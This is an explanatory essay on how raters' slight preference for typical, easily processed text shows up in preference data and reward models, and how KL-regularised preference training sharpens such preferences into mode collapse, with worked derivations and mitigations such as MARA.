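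In *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest* (2017), Graf and Landwehr tested the two-stage model on paid online workers, who are similar to the people who rate AI outputs. In one study, 424 Americans looked at abstract pictures that other people had found easy, moderately hard or hard to process. Some gave a gut reaction, while others thought up a title first. People found easier pictures more pleasing, though the link was weaker among those who had written titles. Interest hardly differed between easy and hard pictures, but people reported more interest in pictures that had become easier for them, and this happened more with the hard pictures and after writing a title.

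In the other study, 502 people judged typical and atypical chairs, lamps and bicycles. They rated typical chairs and lamps as more pleasing and more attractive, and atypical ones as more interesting. Overall attractiveness was more closely related to pleasure than to interest. But atypical bicycles were rated higher than typical ones on all three measures. Graf and Landwehr left bicycles out of the main analysis because they concluded that people had not judged them on looks alone. They decided this after seeing the results, and the exclusion removed the only one of the three products that contradicted the usual preference for typical designs.

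A study of portraits gives a better idea of how much effort can change people's preferences. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, Belke, Leder and Carbon (2015) showed people accessible portraits by painters such as Leonardo and Manet, and challenging ones by painters such as Picasso and Klee. Twelve participants who knew little about art initially rated the challenging portraits 2.72 on a seven-point scale and the accessible ones 4.30. They then rated every portrait on twenty scales, which made them think about each one repeatedly. Afterwards, they rated the challenging portraits 3.78 and the accessible ones 4.42.

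Another twelve novices saw the portraits equally often and for about as long, but did not rate them in between. Their liking for the challenging portraits did not rise (3.00 before, 2.90 after). Half-second glimpses produced no reliable rise either. In a repeat with new portraits, novices' liking for the challenging ones again rose, from 2.48 to 3.25, after they had rated them on many scales. The groups were tiny, and people who knew more about art did not show the same pattern. Still, the comparison suggests that novices came to like the challenging portraits more from thinking about them, not merely from seeing them. The gap between the challenging and accessible portraits narrowed, but the accessible ones were still liked more in both experiments.

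People also have to gain something from the effort, such as finding a meaning. In an experiment by Ball and colleagues, people rated the beauty of abstract paintings that varied in complexity and in how easily viewers could find a meaning in them. Husselman and colleagues report that complex paintings were rated more beautiful than simple ones at the three highest levels of meaning, but complexity made no significant difference at the two lowest.

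### Songs that stand out

The most typical songs do not do best on music charts. Unlike laboratory ratings, which capture a momentary reaction, charts record what large numbers of people chose to hear, often many times.

Askin and Mauskapf, in *What Makes Popular Culture Popular?*, studied nearly 27,000 songs that reached the main American singles chart, the Billboard Hot 100, between 1958 and 2016. They described each song by eleven features of its sound, including tempo, key and "danceability". They then calculated how closely it resembled the songs that had charted in the year before it entered the chart, giving less weight to resemblances between songs from dissimilar genres. After allowing for the artist's earlier hits, the genre and the backing of a major label, they found that highly typical songs were less likely to reach the top than songs that differed somewhat from their competitors.

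The difference was one of degree. The average similarity was 0.81 on Askin and Mauskapf's scale, where 1 means the same profile of features. All the songs had reached the chart, so the study compares bigger hits with smaller ones and cannot show how a very unusual song would fare.

Berger and Packard (2018), in *Are Atypical Things More Popular?*, looked at lyrics instead and found that the more a song's topics differed from those usual in its genre, the more popular it was. The link was weaker in dance music, where words matter less, and in pop. It was also modest. According to MSI's *Insights on Popularity*, lyrics that were 16% more distinctive were associated with a chart position one place higher. Aljanaki (2024), in *Genre-Conformity in the Topics of Lyrics and Song Popularity*, likewise found that songs with unrepresentative lyrics were more popular in most genres.

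Berger and Packard found no such advantage for unusual style, which they measured by small words such as prepositions and conjunctions. Listeners may enjoy a new subject in familiar language. If readers respond the same way, a single score for how typical a text is would mix a quality they notice with one they don't.

These studies are correlational, and they measure popularity rather than which of two items people prefer. A listener who has heard ten similar songs that week has a reason to want something different, but that reason doesn't apply to a person who sees only one pair of outputs.

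### What this suggests for people who rate AI outputs

None of these experiments involved people comparing AI outputs, so the predictions that follow are inferences from pictures, products and songs.

A rater who compares two outputs quickly will probably prefer the typical one. The rater has little time to become interested in the other, and seeing them side by side makes any difference in ease of processing noticeable, as it did when old and new Japanese characters appeared together. Judging by the effects for faces and dot patterns, the preference is probably slight, and it should fade when both outputs are equally easy to read. This may be common, since models produce mostly fluent prose.

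A rater who reads slowly should rate unusual outputs more favourably if the extra effort reveals their merit. A second look should help an unexpected metaphor that turns out to be apt, but not one that stays obscure. The portrait experiments suggest that careful reading would weaken the preference for typical outputs without reversing it. The question raters are asked also matters, since someone asked which of two stories is more interesting may choose the atypical one even after finding the other more pleasant. For a request such as how to reset a router, the reader wants a working answer, so a theory of aesthetic interest may have little relevance.

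Readers who dislike machine-sounding prose are like the students who saw Blubs beside dental treatment. The results of Vogel and colleagues suggest that these readers would like the most typical examples of such prose least. For this to affect ratings, raters must already dislike such prose when they make their choices, and they must recognise the text as machine-like. The contractors who rated outputs for InstructGPT worked before ChatGPT had made chatbot prose familiar to the public, so they may not have developed this dislike.

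Whether people like something may depend on the task they are given. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* (Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman, 2024) describes experiments with androgynous faces. People who only had to detect faces found them easy to process and liked them, while people who had to sort faces into male and female found the same ones hard to process and disliked them. Similarly, a tidy answer with a cheerful opening might please a rater judging its helpfulness but annoy one who is wondering whether a chatbot wrote it.

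A phrase can be typical of chatbots but rare in human writing. A reader who dislikes it may be rejecting it as typical of chatbot writing, which they dislike, or may prefer prose that is typical of people. The second explanation is consistent with typicality bias. To separate the two, an experimenter would need phrases that are equally common in human writing but differ in how strongly readers associate them with chatbots.

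## Typicality in the preference data used to train language models

People slightly prefer typical faces and dot patterns, but the argument about preference training holds only if they also rate typical chatbot answers more highly. Zhang and colleagues reported a test of this in a paper first posted in October 2025 and published in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. Among answers that people had scored as equally correct, those that were more predictable, as measured by a base model, tended to get higher helpfulness scores. This could be due to typicality bias, or predictable answers may often be better in ways that a correctness score doesn't measure.

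### The HelpSteer estimate

The test uses a formula that splits the reward for an answer y to a request x into two parts, plus noise:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise

The first part, r_true, is how well the answer does the task. The second part is the typicality weight α times the answer's typicality, measured as the logarithm of the probability that a base model gives the answer. If raters cared only about the task, α would be zero. A positive α means that typical answers get a bonus.

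To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues needed separate scores for quality and approval. They used HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people scored each answer for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same request and had the same correctness score. They measured each answer's typicality as the average log probability that a base model assigned to its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They did this with two models, Llama 3.1 405B Base and GLM 4.5 Base. They then used the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate how well a difference in typicality predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness score.

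They also analysed all 28,283 pairs, including those with different correctness scores, and adjusted for the difference statistically.

| Base model | Pairs | α | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874 with equal correctness | 0.57 | 17 points |
| GLM 4.5 | 6,874 with equal correctness | 0.65 | 19 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | all 28,283, adjusted | 0.46 | 28 points |
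| GLM 4.5 | all 28,283, adjusted | 0.49 | 29 points |

The last column compares the chance of winning for an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival with the chance for one that is one standard deviation more typical. For Llama and the matched pairs, the chance rises from about 41% to about 59%. The more typical answer therefore beats even odds by about 9 points, somewhat more than the 5 points estimated earlier for two faces. The estimates of α are precise, with standard errors of about 0.07 for the matched pairs, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

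The weight α is smaller in the full dataset, so the larger changes there do not mean that the bias is stronger. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that typicality varies about twice as much between paired answers there, so one standard deviation is a bigger gap in typicality.

To calculate what training does to whole answers, one cannot simply insert 0.57 for α in the formula. The formula uses the probability of a whole answer, while the estimate uses the average per token. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the whole answer (0.57 divided by 200).

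### What else a base model's probability may track

The estimate measures typicality bias only if two answers with the same correctness score are equally good at the task, and often they are not. Suppose two answers correctly explain how to descale a kettle, but one is clear and the other has garbled grammar and repeats a step. A base model would probably assign the garbled answer a lower probability, and even a rater with no preference for typical text would find it less helpful.

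Nvidia's raters scored answers for correctness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (*HelpSteer2-Preference*, 2024), but Zhang and colleagues adjusted only for correctness. Adding the coherence score to their analysis would show how much of α remains when answers are equally coherent.

Matching on correctness is also imperfect because the score is coarse. An answer with a trivial slip can get the same score as one with a slightly more serious slip. If more typical answers tend to contain fewer slips, some of that difference in quality remains within the matched pairs and makes α look larger.

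Length could have a similar effect. A separate team, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. They report in *From Lists to Emojis* that preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Longer texts can also look more predictable per token, because the first few tokens are the hardest to guess and make up a smaller share of a long text.

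In an extreme case from *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), a model answered a request for a story with the single word "Silence". Scored without the request, this answer looked about three times as surprising per token as an ordinary story. Nik Khah and Bahreini fixed the problem by giving the scoring model the request first, as Zhang and colleagues' formula also does, but they still adjusted for length when they studied preferences. Zhang and colleagues' analysis does not adjust for length, so α may partly measure a preference for longer, more complete answers.

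Raters' explanations of their preferences are inconclusive. When Nvidia's researchers later asked raters to justify their preferences, 90.1% of the explanations mentioned qualities close to the official criteria, and only 5.9% mentioned style. The instructions to concentrate on substance may have worked, but the theory of hedonic fluency predicts that ease influences people most when they don't notice where the feeling comes from. A rater who enjoyed familiar wording could sincerely write that the answer was clear, which is one of the official criteria.

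The French government's chatbot comparison service has a similar problem with its votes. *compar:IA* (2026) notes that style is difficult to separate from genuine preference when users can ask for anything. It adds that users may judge a faster answer to be more fluent or reliable, whatever it contains. That would resemble the experiment in which people liked a shape more when a listening task was easy.

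A stronger test would present the same content in common and uncommon wording, after other readers had confirmed that both versions were equally clear. Most of the likely confounds would raise α, so without such a test it is best read as an upper estimate of the bias in HelpSteer.

### The same pattern in labels from GPT-4

Zhang and colleagues also ran a simpler check on 2,500 preference pairs from each of four datasets. They counted how often each of five base models, made by Google, Meta and Alibaba, gave the preferred answer the higher probability. If probability were unrelated to preference, this would happen 50% of the time.

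| Dataset | Source of the labels | Agreement across the five base models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| Skywork | A mixture | 58.8–61.7% |

With 2,500 pairs, sampling error is about two percentage points either way, so the lowest figure is indistinguishable from chance. The other figures are higher, but they are raw counts, so a preference for better answers could explain them.

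All five base models agreed more with GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback than with people's labels in TL;DR. The difference in tasks could explain this gap, but the models also agreed with GPT-4's labels about as much as they did with people's labels in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by human tendencies such as mere exposure and processing fluency, but those theories do not directly apply to GPT-4.

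GPT-4 may have learned the same preference from human ratings during its own training. Alternatively, both GPT-4 and people may prefer better answers, to which base models happen to assign higher probability. UltraFeedback gives some support to this second explanation, because base models agree with its labels as much as with HelpSteer2's, even though *From Lists to Emojis* found that UltraFeedback's labels favour formatting less than those in other datasets. This weaker preference for formatting may arise because GPT-4 scored each answer for specific qualities, such as truthfulness and following instructions, and the preferences were derived from those scores.

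Models that act as judges may also favour text that is predictable to them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined why such judges favour answers from related models. The judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of these answers as to tokens from unrelated models. Adjusting for this difference reduced the apparent favouritism by 61%, in an analysis that already accounted for quality, style and length. However, *Who Judges Matters* warns that predictability may reflect quality that the judge is right to value. The same problem affects the HelpSteer estimate.

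Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether tuning makes language models favour predictable stories when they act as judges. They used two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and had a copy from each stage of training judge 200 pairs of very short stories written by the other family. When the models were asked which story was better, no tuned model's estimated preference for the predictable story was even one percentage point higher than its base model's. The data are still consistent with an increase of up to about five points on the pairs that differed most.

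Before any preference training, OLMo-2's base model had a bias towards predictable stories of about two points on an average pair. Zephyr's base model showed no such bias. In these families, then, preference data did not noticeably create or strengthen the judges' bias towards predictable writing. GPT-4 is a far more capable model with different training, so any such bias in its labels could still have another origin.

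The wording of the question affected the judges' choices more than predictability did. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which story was more creative, tuned judges could no longer reliably distinguish a story from the same words in random order, and one judge chose the scrambled version 87% of the time.

### What reward models overvalue

A reward model can acquire a bias that its raters do not have. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features that often appear in chatbot answers: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they used a language model to rewrite answers to have more of it while changing little else. They then compared the choices of four reward models with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs of answers per feature.

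The reward models tended to choose answers with these features, while people slightly preferred answers without them. The average correlation between a feature's presence and the choice of answer was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

The results vary widely between features, which the averages don't show. Reward models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of cases, but people also preferred lists, and the two disagreed only about 15% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance, so the preference for those features comes mostly from the reward models.

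All four reward models were trained on the Skywork collection, so Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the problem in 2,500 of its answer pairs. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time; for lists, the figure was 65.5%. The labels come from a mixture of sources, so they don't reflect human preferences alone.

When an experimenter adds jargon to an answer without adding any knowledge, people dislike it but reward models still reward it. A plausible explanation is that technical terms often accompany real expertise in ordinary answers, so raters who choose the more knowledgeable answer will often choose the one with more jargon. A reward model trained on those choices may learn to reward the jargon itself.

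A reward model could acquire a typicality bias in the same way, even if none of its raters had one. If clear answers usually have predictable wording, training on ratings from people who care only about clarity could produce a model that favours predictable wording for its own sake. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not measure typicality, and a preference for jargon may even favour less typical text, since technical terms are rare in general writing. Their results show, however, that an estimate of α from human ratings need not match the α of a reward model trained on them.

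*From Lists to Emojis* shows that a reward model can learn to prefer lists or bold type from very little data. The researchers removed every pair containing lists from a training set, and the resulting reward model chose an answer with a list over the same answer without one 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the answer with a list always won, making up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favouring bold type raised the model's preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The added pairs were consistent, whereas real raters often disagree, so the same number of real choices would probably have a weaker effect.

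Reward models do not all favour the same formatting. In pairs that differed only in formatting, one reward model chose bold type 95.5% of the time but emojis only 15% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, chose emojis 87% of the time. In the datasets, GPT-4 generally favoured the same formatting as people did, but more strongly. It also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. Developers who replace human raters with GPT-4 would therefore strengthen some human preferences and add some that people do not have.

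### Readers of AI poetry and fiction

Poems and stories can't be matched on correctness, but studies of readers give some idea of who likes AI writing and why. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery compared poems by ChatGPT with poems by famous poets. Readers did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart, and judged the ChatGPT poems to be human-written more often than the poets' poems.

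In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. People who knew nothing about the authorship preferred the AI poems. Nature Asia reports that people who believed a poem was by AI rated it lower on 13 of the qualities, whoever had written it. These lower ratings fit the earlier suggestion that readers can come to dislike AI writing as a category.

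Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler, that non-experts found them easier to understand, and that these readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence. This is consistent with processing fluency, but a simple poem is not necessarily typical. The computer scientist Ernest Davis judged the poems poor in his reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). If he is right, the readers' preference is better evidence that ease of understanding can outweigh quality.

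Later work on fiction looks at experts and other readers separately. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked writers trained at leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same task. The judges were 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers, none of whom knew which passages humans had written.

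Going by the published odds ratios, the trained writers chose the AI passage as better written about 27% of the time, and the general readers, judging the same passages, about 57%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the reasons readers gave in a study with the same design. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often said a passage was "easier to follow". Experts wrote more about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

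The general readers' reasons fit a preference for easily processed text, but a second part of the 2025 study makes it doubtful that they simply liked typical chatbot prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of individual authors, which removed much of its usual style. Detection software recognised 97% of the ordinary AI passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. If general readers had liked the AI passages mainly for the usual style, they should have chosen them less often after fine-tuning. Instead, they chose the AI passage about 70% of the time, and the trained writers chose it 58% of the time.

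Fine-tuning may also have improved the passages, and they may still have been typical of published fiction. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a preference for writing typical of chatbots than against a preference for writing typical of humans.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, compared earlier studies containing 1,471 stories and found an even wider range of opinion. Business students preferred AI texts in 57.6% of cases, literature students in 23%, and two groups of literary experts in 13% and 2%. But these groups read different texts. The business students compared a small model's writing with that of average writers, while the most critical experts compared chatbots' writing with stories from *The New Yorker*. Expertise therefore explains only part of the range. Chakrabarty and colleagues' study is stronger evidence that experts and lay readers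 differ, because both groups read the same passages.

Marco and colleagues also measured how predictable each text was to a language model. This measure predicted the choices of lay readers and experts about equally well, but the direction of the association varied. The human stories that literature students favoured tended to be more predictable than the AI ones, while the human stories that experts favoured in *The New Yorker* comparison were less predictable. Marco and colleagues used a tuned chatbot to measure predictability, so a high score may partly mean that a text resembles chatbot prose.

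General readers also disagree widely with one another. In the comparisons with ordinary AI passages, their agreement about quality was 0.08, against 0.41 for the trained writers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that when agreement is this close to chance, a majority vote depends heavily on who is in the sample. Preference pairs for creative writing may therefore contain a small average liking for easy prose among individual tastes that vary widely. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can learn the average, but it cannot represent those tastes separately.

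## How training enlarges a small preference

Raters slightly favour the more predictable of two chatbot answers, so outputs will become much more typical only if training enlarges that preference. Zhang and colleagues derive such an effect from the standard training objective. Their algebra is correct, but applying it to real answers requires care with units, and the objective also enlarges preferences unrelated to typicality.

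### From a bonus to an exponent

For a single request, let p(y) be the base model's probability of giving answer y, and π(y) the trained model's. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / p(y))

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the usual way to find the maximum. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on every answer. For every y, then,

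r(y) − β (ln(π(y) / p(y)) + 1) = a constant

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the probability of each answer is its right-hand side divided by the sum of the right-hand sides for all answers. The trained model is the base model reweighted by reward, and a smaller β makes the reweighting stronger.

Zhang and colleagues' reward is q(y) + α ln p(y), where q(y) is the answer's true quality and α the typicality weight. (Their noise term is the same for every answer to a request, so it cancels.) Because exp(α ln p(y)/β) equals p(y) raised to the power α/β, the solution becomes

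π(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(q(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If raters have no typicality bias, γ is 1 and only quality changes the base model's proportions. If α is positive, γ is above 1, so common answers become more likely and rare ones less likely. The effect depends on the size of α relative to β, so even a small bias has a large effect if β is smaller.

Suppose a request has three equally good answers, to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When α equals β, γ is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their total of 0.38 gives the trained model's probabilities, which are about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. When α is four times β, γ is 5, and the first answer's probability rises to about 0.92.

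| Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The derivation assumes that the same model defines typicality and is the starting point for the KL penalty. But developers usually start preference training from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. The solution then multiplies that model's probability for each answer by the base model's probability raised to the power α/β. The typicality bonus still favours answers that were likely under the base model, but it adjusts probabilities that fine-tuning may already have changed.

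Zhang and colleagues compare this sharpening to lowering a model's temperature setting, which makes likely tokens even likelier at each step. The comparison is loose, because sharpening single tokens is different from sharpening whole responses. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction and analyses the extreme case in which the reward is only the base model's log probability.

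Sharpening the probabilities of single words can favour a different answer from sharpening those of whole answers. A model might open a joke with "Why" 60% of the time and with "A" 40% of the time, where "Why" leads to ten equally likely jokes and "A" always leads to the same one. Squaring the probabilities of the first word raises the share of "Why" to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole jokes instead gives the single "A" joke 82%, because each "Why" joke started at only 6%. Sharpening whole answers favours an answer with one stock wording over an idea that a writer could phrase in many ways.

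### When the typical answer beats a better one

So far the answers have been equally good. Now suppose that a base model gives a familiar, slightly oversimplified explanation 80% of the time, and a factually more accurate one 20% of the time. Let the quality gap be the accurate answer's true quality minus the typical answer's. The reward favours the typical answer if its typicality bonus exceeds this gap:

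quality gap < α ln(p_typical / p_accurate)

The trained model gives the typical answer more often than the accurate one under a looser condition, because it also inherits the base model's habits:

quality gap < (α + β) ln(p_typical / p_accurate)

The logarithm of 0.8/0.2 is 1.39, so with α and β both at 0.1, the limits are 0.14 and 0.28. At a quality gap of 0.2, which lies between them, raters would choose the accurate answer slightly more often than not, but the trained model would give it only 32% of the time.

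| Quality gap | Raters choosing the accurate answer | Trained model, no bias (β = 0.1) | Trained model, α = 0.1 (β = 0.1) | Trained model, α = 0.1 (β = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 40% | 15% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 65% | 32% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 54% | 83% | 56% | more than 99% |

The last three columns show how often the trained model gives the accurate answer, and the raters' percentages include their typicality bias. At a gap of 0.2, training raises the accurate answer's share from 20% to 32%. Without the bias, it would have risen to 65%, so the bias removes most of the improvement that training could have brought. Training pushes the accurate answer below its original 20% only at a gap of 0.1, where the typical answer earns the higher reward.

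Lowering β can help either the typical or the accurate answer, because weaker ties to the base model let the reward decide. At a gap of 0.2 the accurate answer wins easily, but at 0.1 it almost disappears. A developer whose model collapses onto familiar answers therefore cannot assume that a higher β would make it more accurate.

The condition also requires the typical answer to be worse, but it is often better. Huang and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model, gave noticeably higher probabilities to its correct solutions than to its incorrect ones on problems from the mathematics test MATH. They also had seven models answer each question from six tasks 50 times and kept the answer that the model rated most probable. This was often more accurate than building one answer from the most likely token at each step. For problems like these, a bonus for typicality could raise accuracy.

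### Short answers and long ones

Zhang and colleagues' estimate of the bias, an α of 0.57, is per token, so for a whole answer it has to be divided by the number of tokens before it goes into the formula. Without that division, and with a β of 0.1, γ would be 6.7, enough to give the likeliest of the three answers about 97% of the probability.

Zhang and colleagues do not make this conversion, but the arithmetic is simple. At β = 0.1, the weight of about 0.003 for a 200-token answer makes γ about 1.03. For a ten-token answer, γ is about 1.57. In the example, an exponent of 1.57 changes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.59, 0.27 and 0.14, while 1.03 changes each by less than 0.01.

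*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) multiplies its β of 0.05 by the length of a typical response when the training method switches from scoring whole responses to scoring the average token, to keep the penalty equally strong.

The results depend on β as well as length. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tested β values from 0.01 to 0.3 for a common method that trains models directly on preference pairs. Over that range, γ for a 200-token answer runs from about 1.01 to 1.29.

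An exponent close to 1 can still matter, because long answers differ enormously in probability. In Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 times the odds of winning. That is a reward gap of 0.35, whatever the length of the answers. Training at β = 0.1 divides the gap by 0.1, which multiplies the odds of the more typical answer over its rival by exp(3.5), or about 33.

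The two calculations are consistent. One standard deviation is about 0.6 per token, so two 200-token answers that far apart differ by about 120 in total log probability. With a difference that large, even an extra 0.003 in the exponent's numerator has a noticeable effect. The measured bias could therefore strongly discourage long answers with much less predictable wording throughout, though it would hardly affect a choice between two long answers that the base model finds about equally likely.

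Zhang and colleagues' main examples, such as naming a US state or telling a joke, have short answers and a larger exponent. However, they estimated α from ratings of ordinary chatbot answers, many of them much longer, and people may not rate one-word answers with the same bias per token. The estimate of 0.57 is also probably too high, since it may partly reflect differences in clarity and length. Finally, the formula describes the best possible solution, and training often stops before a model reaches it.

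### How training enlarges any preference

Training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β whether they preferred an answer because it was clearer, politer, more unusual or anything else. If 55% of raters prefer one answer, the reward gap is 0.2. At β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(4), or about 55. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the trained model would give the preferred one 98% of the time and the other 2%.

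Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse". In their example, 51% of raters prefer one answer to another, and a model trained without a KL penalty always gives the majority's answer, even with a perfect reward model.

A KL penalty preserves some of the minority answers, but it also carries over the starting model's biases. At β = 1, the trained model's odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the starting model's odds. Suppose 70% of raters prefer apples to oranges, and a model recommends apples 80% of the time before training. After training, it recommends them 90% of the time, which is higher than both the raters' figure and its original one. The result would match the raters' split only if the model had started out recommending both fruits equally often.

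Xiao and colleagues measured how uneven these starting preferences are in two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two responses to each request and compared the probabilities the model assigned them. One response often had almost all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is the main reason. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls roughly exponentially as the response gets longer. The starting model can therefore seem to favour one answer overwhelmingly just because it is shorter, even if its wording is no more typical.

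Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a reward for spreading probability widely. The best solution then gives each answer with probability proportional to exp(r(y)), which reproduces the raters' split. On its own, this reward made OPT-1.3B write unnatural text, because most possible strings of tokens are nonsense and the reward model had not learned to reject them. They therefore applied it only to responses to which the starting model assigned a reasonably high probability. The remaining mismatch with the reward model, measured by KL divergence, was 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 2.23 under standard training, and 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, compared with 1.16.

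Matching the raters' split is a sensible aim for questions of taste, but on questions of fact it would make a model give a wrong answer as often as raters mistakenly preferred that answer.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out more generally that a collapsed model is often the objective's best solution. More data, better optimisation or unlimited computing power would only bring the model closer to it. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by more than 10^43. Even a trivial difference in reward, including one caused by random error in the reward model, then leaves only one answer.

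KL divergence can be measured in two directions, which give different results depending on which of two models supplies the answers being averaged. GX-Chen and colleagues show that training with either direction can have a varied or a collapsed solution, depending mainly on β and on how the rewards compare with the starting model's probabilities. This conflicts with a common explanation of collapse, which blames the direction used. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that reverse KL, the standard direction, which averages over the trained model's answers, makes methods prone to settling on one solution.

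### Collapse when rewards are equal

If two answers have exactly the same reward, the exponential factor cancels and the ideal solution keeps their original ratio at any β. GX-Chen and colleagues emphasise that this preserves the starting model's bias. An answer that was 15 times as common as an equally rewarded one stays 15 times as common. In Zhang and colleagues' account, however, if raters prefer the more typical of two equally good answers, that answer receives a higher reward and the ratio grows.

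In practice, the ratio can also grow when the rewards are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce 1 or 2 at random. A program gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Across several values of β, all but one of the standard runs ended with the model producing only one number. In most of those runs the number was 1, which the model had favoured before training.

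The formula for the ideal solution cannot explain the runs that ended with only 2s, since it would have kept more 1s than 2s. The cause must lie partly in training. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) describe a process that could contribute, in which a model tries common answers more often, so those answers receive more updates. In their idealised version, training raises an answer's score at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average.

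Suppose that a model gives one correct answer half the time, another 30% of the time and wrong answers the remaining 20%. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.8, and both correct answers exceed it by 0.2. The more common one gains probability at a rate of 0.10 and the rarer one at 0.06, so the gap widens although they earn the same reward. The effect weakens as wrong answers disappear, because neither correct answer then beats the average by much. A KL penalty also counteracts it. Sampling the rarer answer unusually often early in training, by chance, could give it the lead instead.

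As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often its outcome appears. On a grid with several equally rewarded regions, standard training concentrated on one, while the modified version found them all.

A model's limits can also cause collapse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that when rewards are either right or wrong, lowering β should ideally remove the wrong answers and keep the right ones in their original proportions. But a model may be unable to represent that solution. In a small example, the model generated sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence was correct if its first and last digits matched. The model chose each digit based only on the one before, so it had no record of the first digit when it chose the last.

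Nine sequences are correct, but such a model cannot produce all nine in their original proportions without also making mistakes. It can avoid mistakes simply by copying the previous digit each time, which yields only 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.2, it produced one of these three about 97% of the time. At β = 0.1, it produced 000 alone 97% of the time. Other settings came closer to the ideal proportions but made more mistakes, so they scored worse on the objective. Dymetman argues that language models, though far more capable, face a similar difficulty, because memorising one correct response is easier than spreading probability correctly over all of them.

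### Paying rare answers more

GX-Chen and colleagues use their formula to design rewards that prevent collapse. Two answers end up equally likely if the rarer one's reward is higher by β times the logarithm of the ratio of their original probabilities. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation or MARA, applies this rule during training:

1. Choose a threshold above which an answer counts as good.
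2. Among the good answers in a batch, pick the one that the starting model found most likely, called the anchor.
3. Give every good answer the anchor's reward plus β ln(p_anchor / p(y)).
4. Leave the rewards of the other answers unchanged.

With β = 0.1, the three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 get extra rewards of 0, 0.05 and 0.09. The trained model then gives each answer a third of the time. In terms of the sharpening formula, MARA sets α to −β for good answers, which makes γ zero and removes the starting model's preferences among them.

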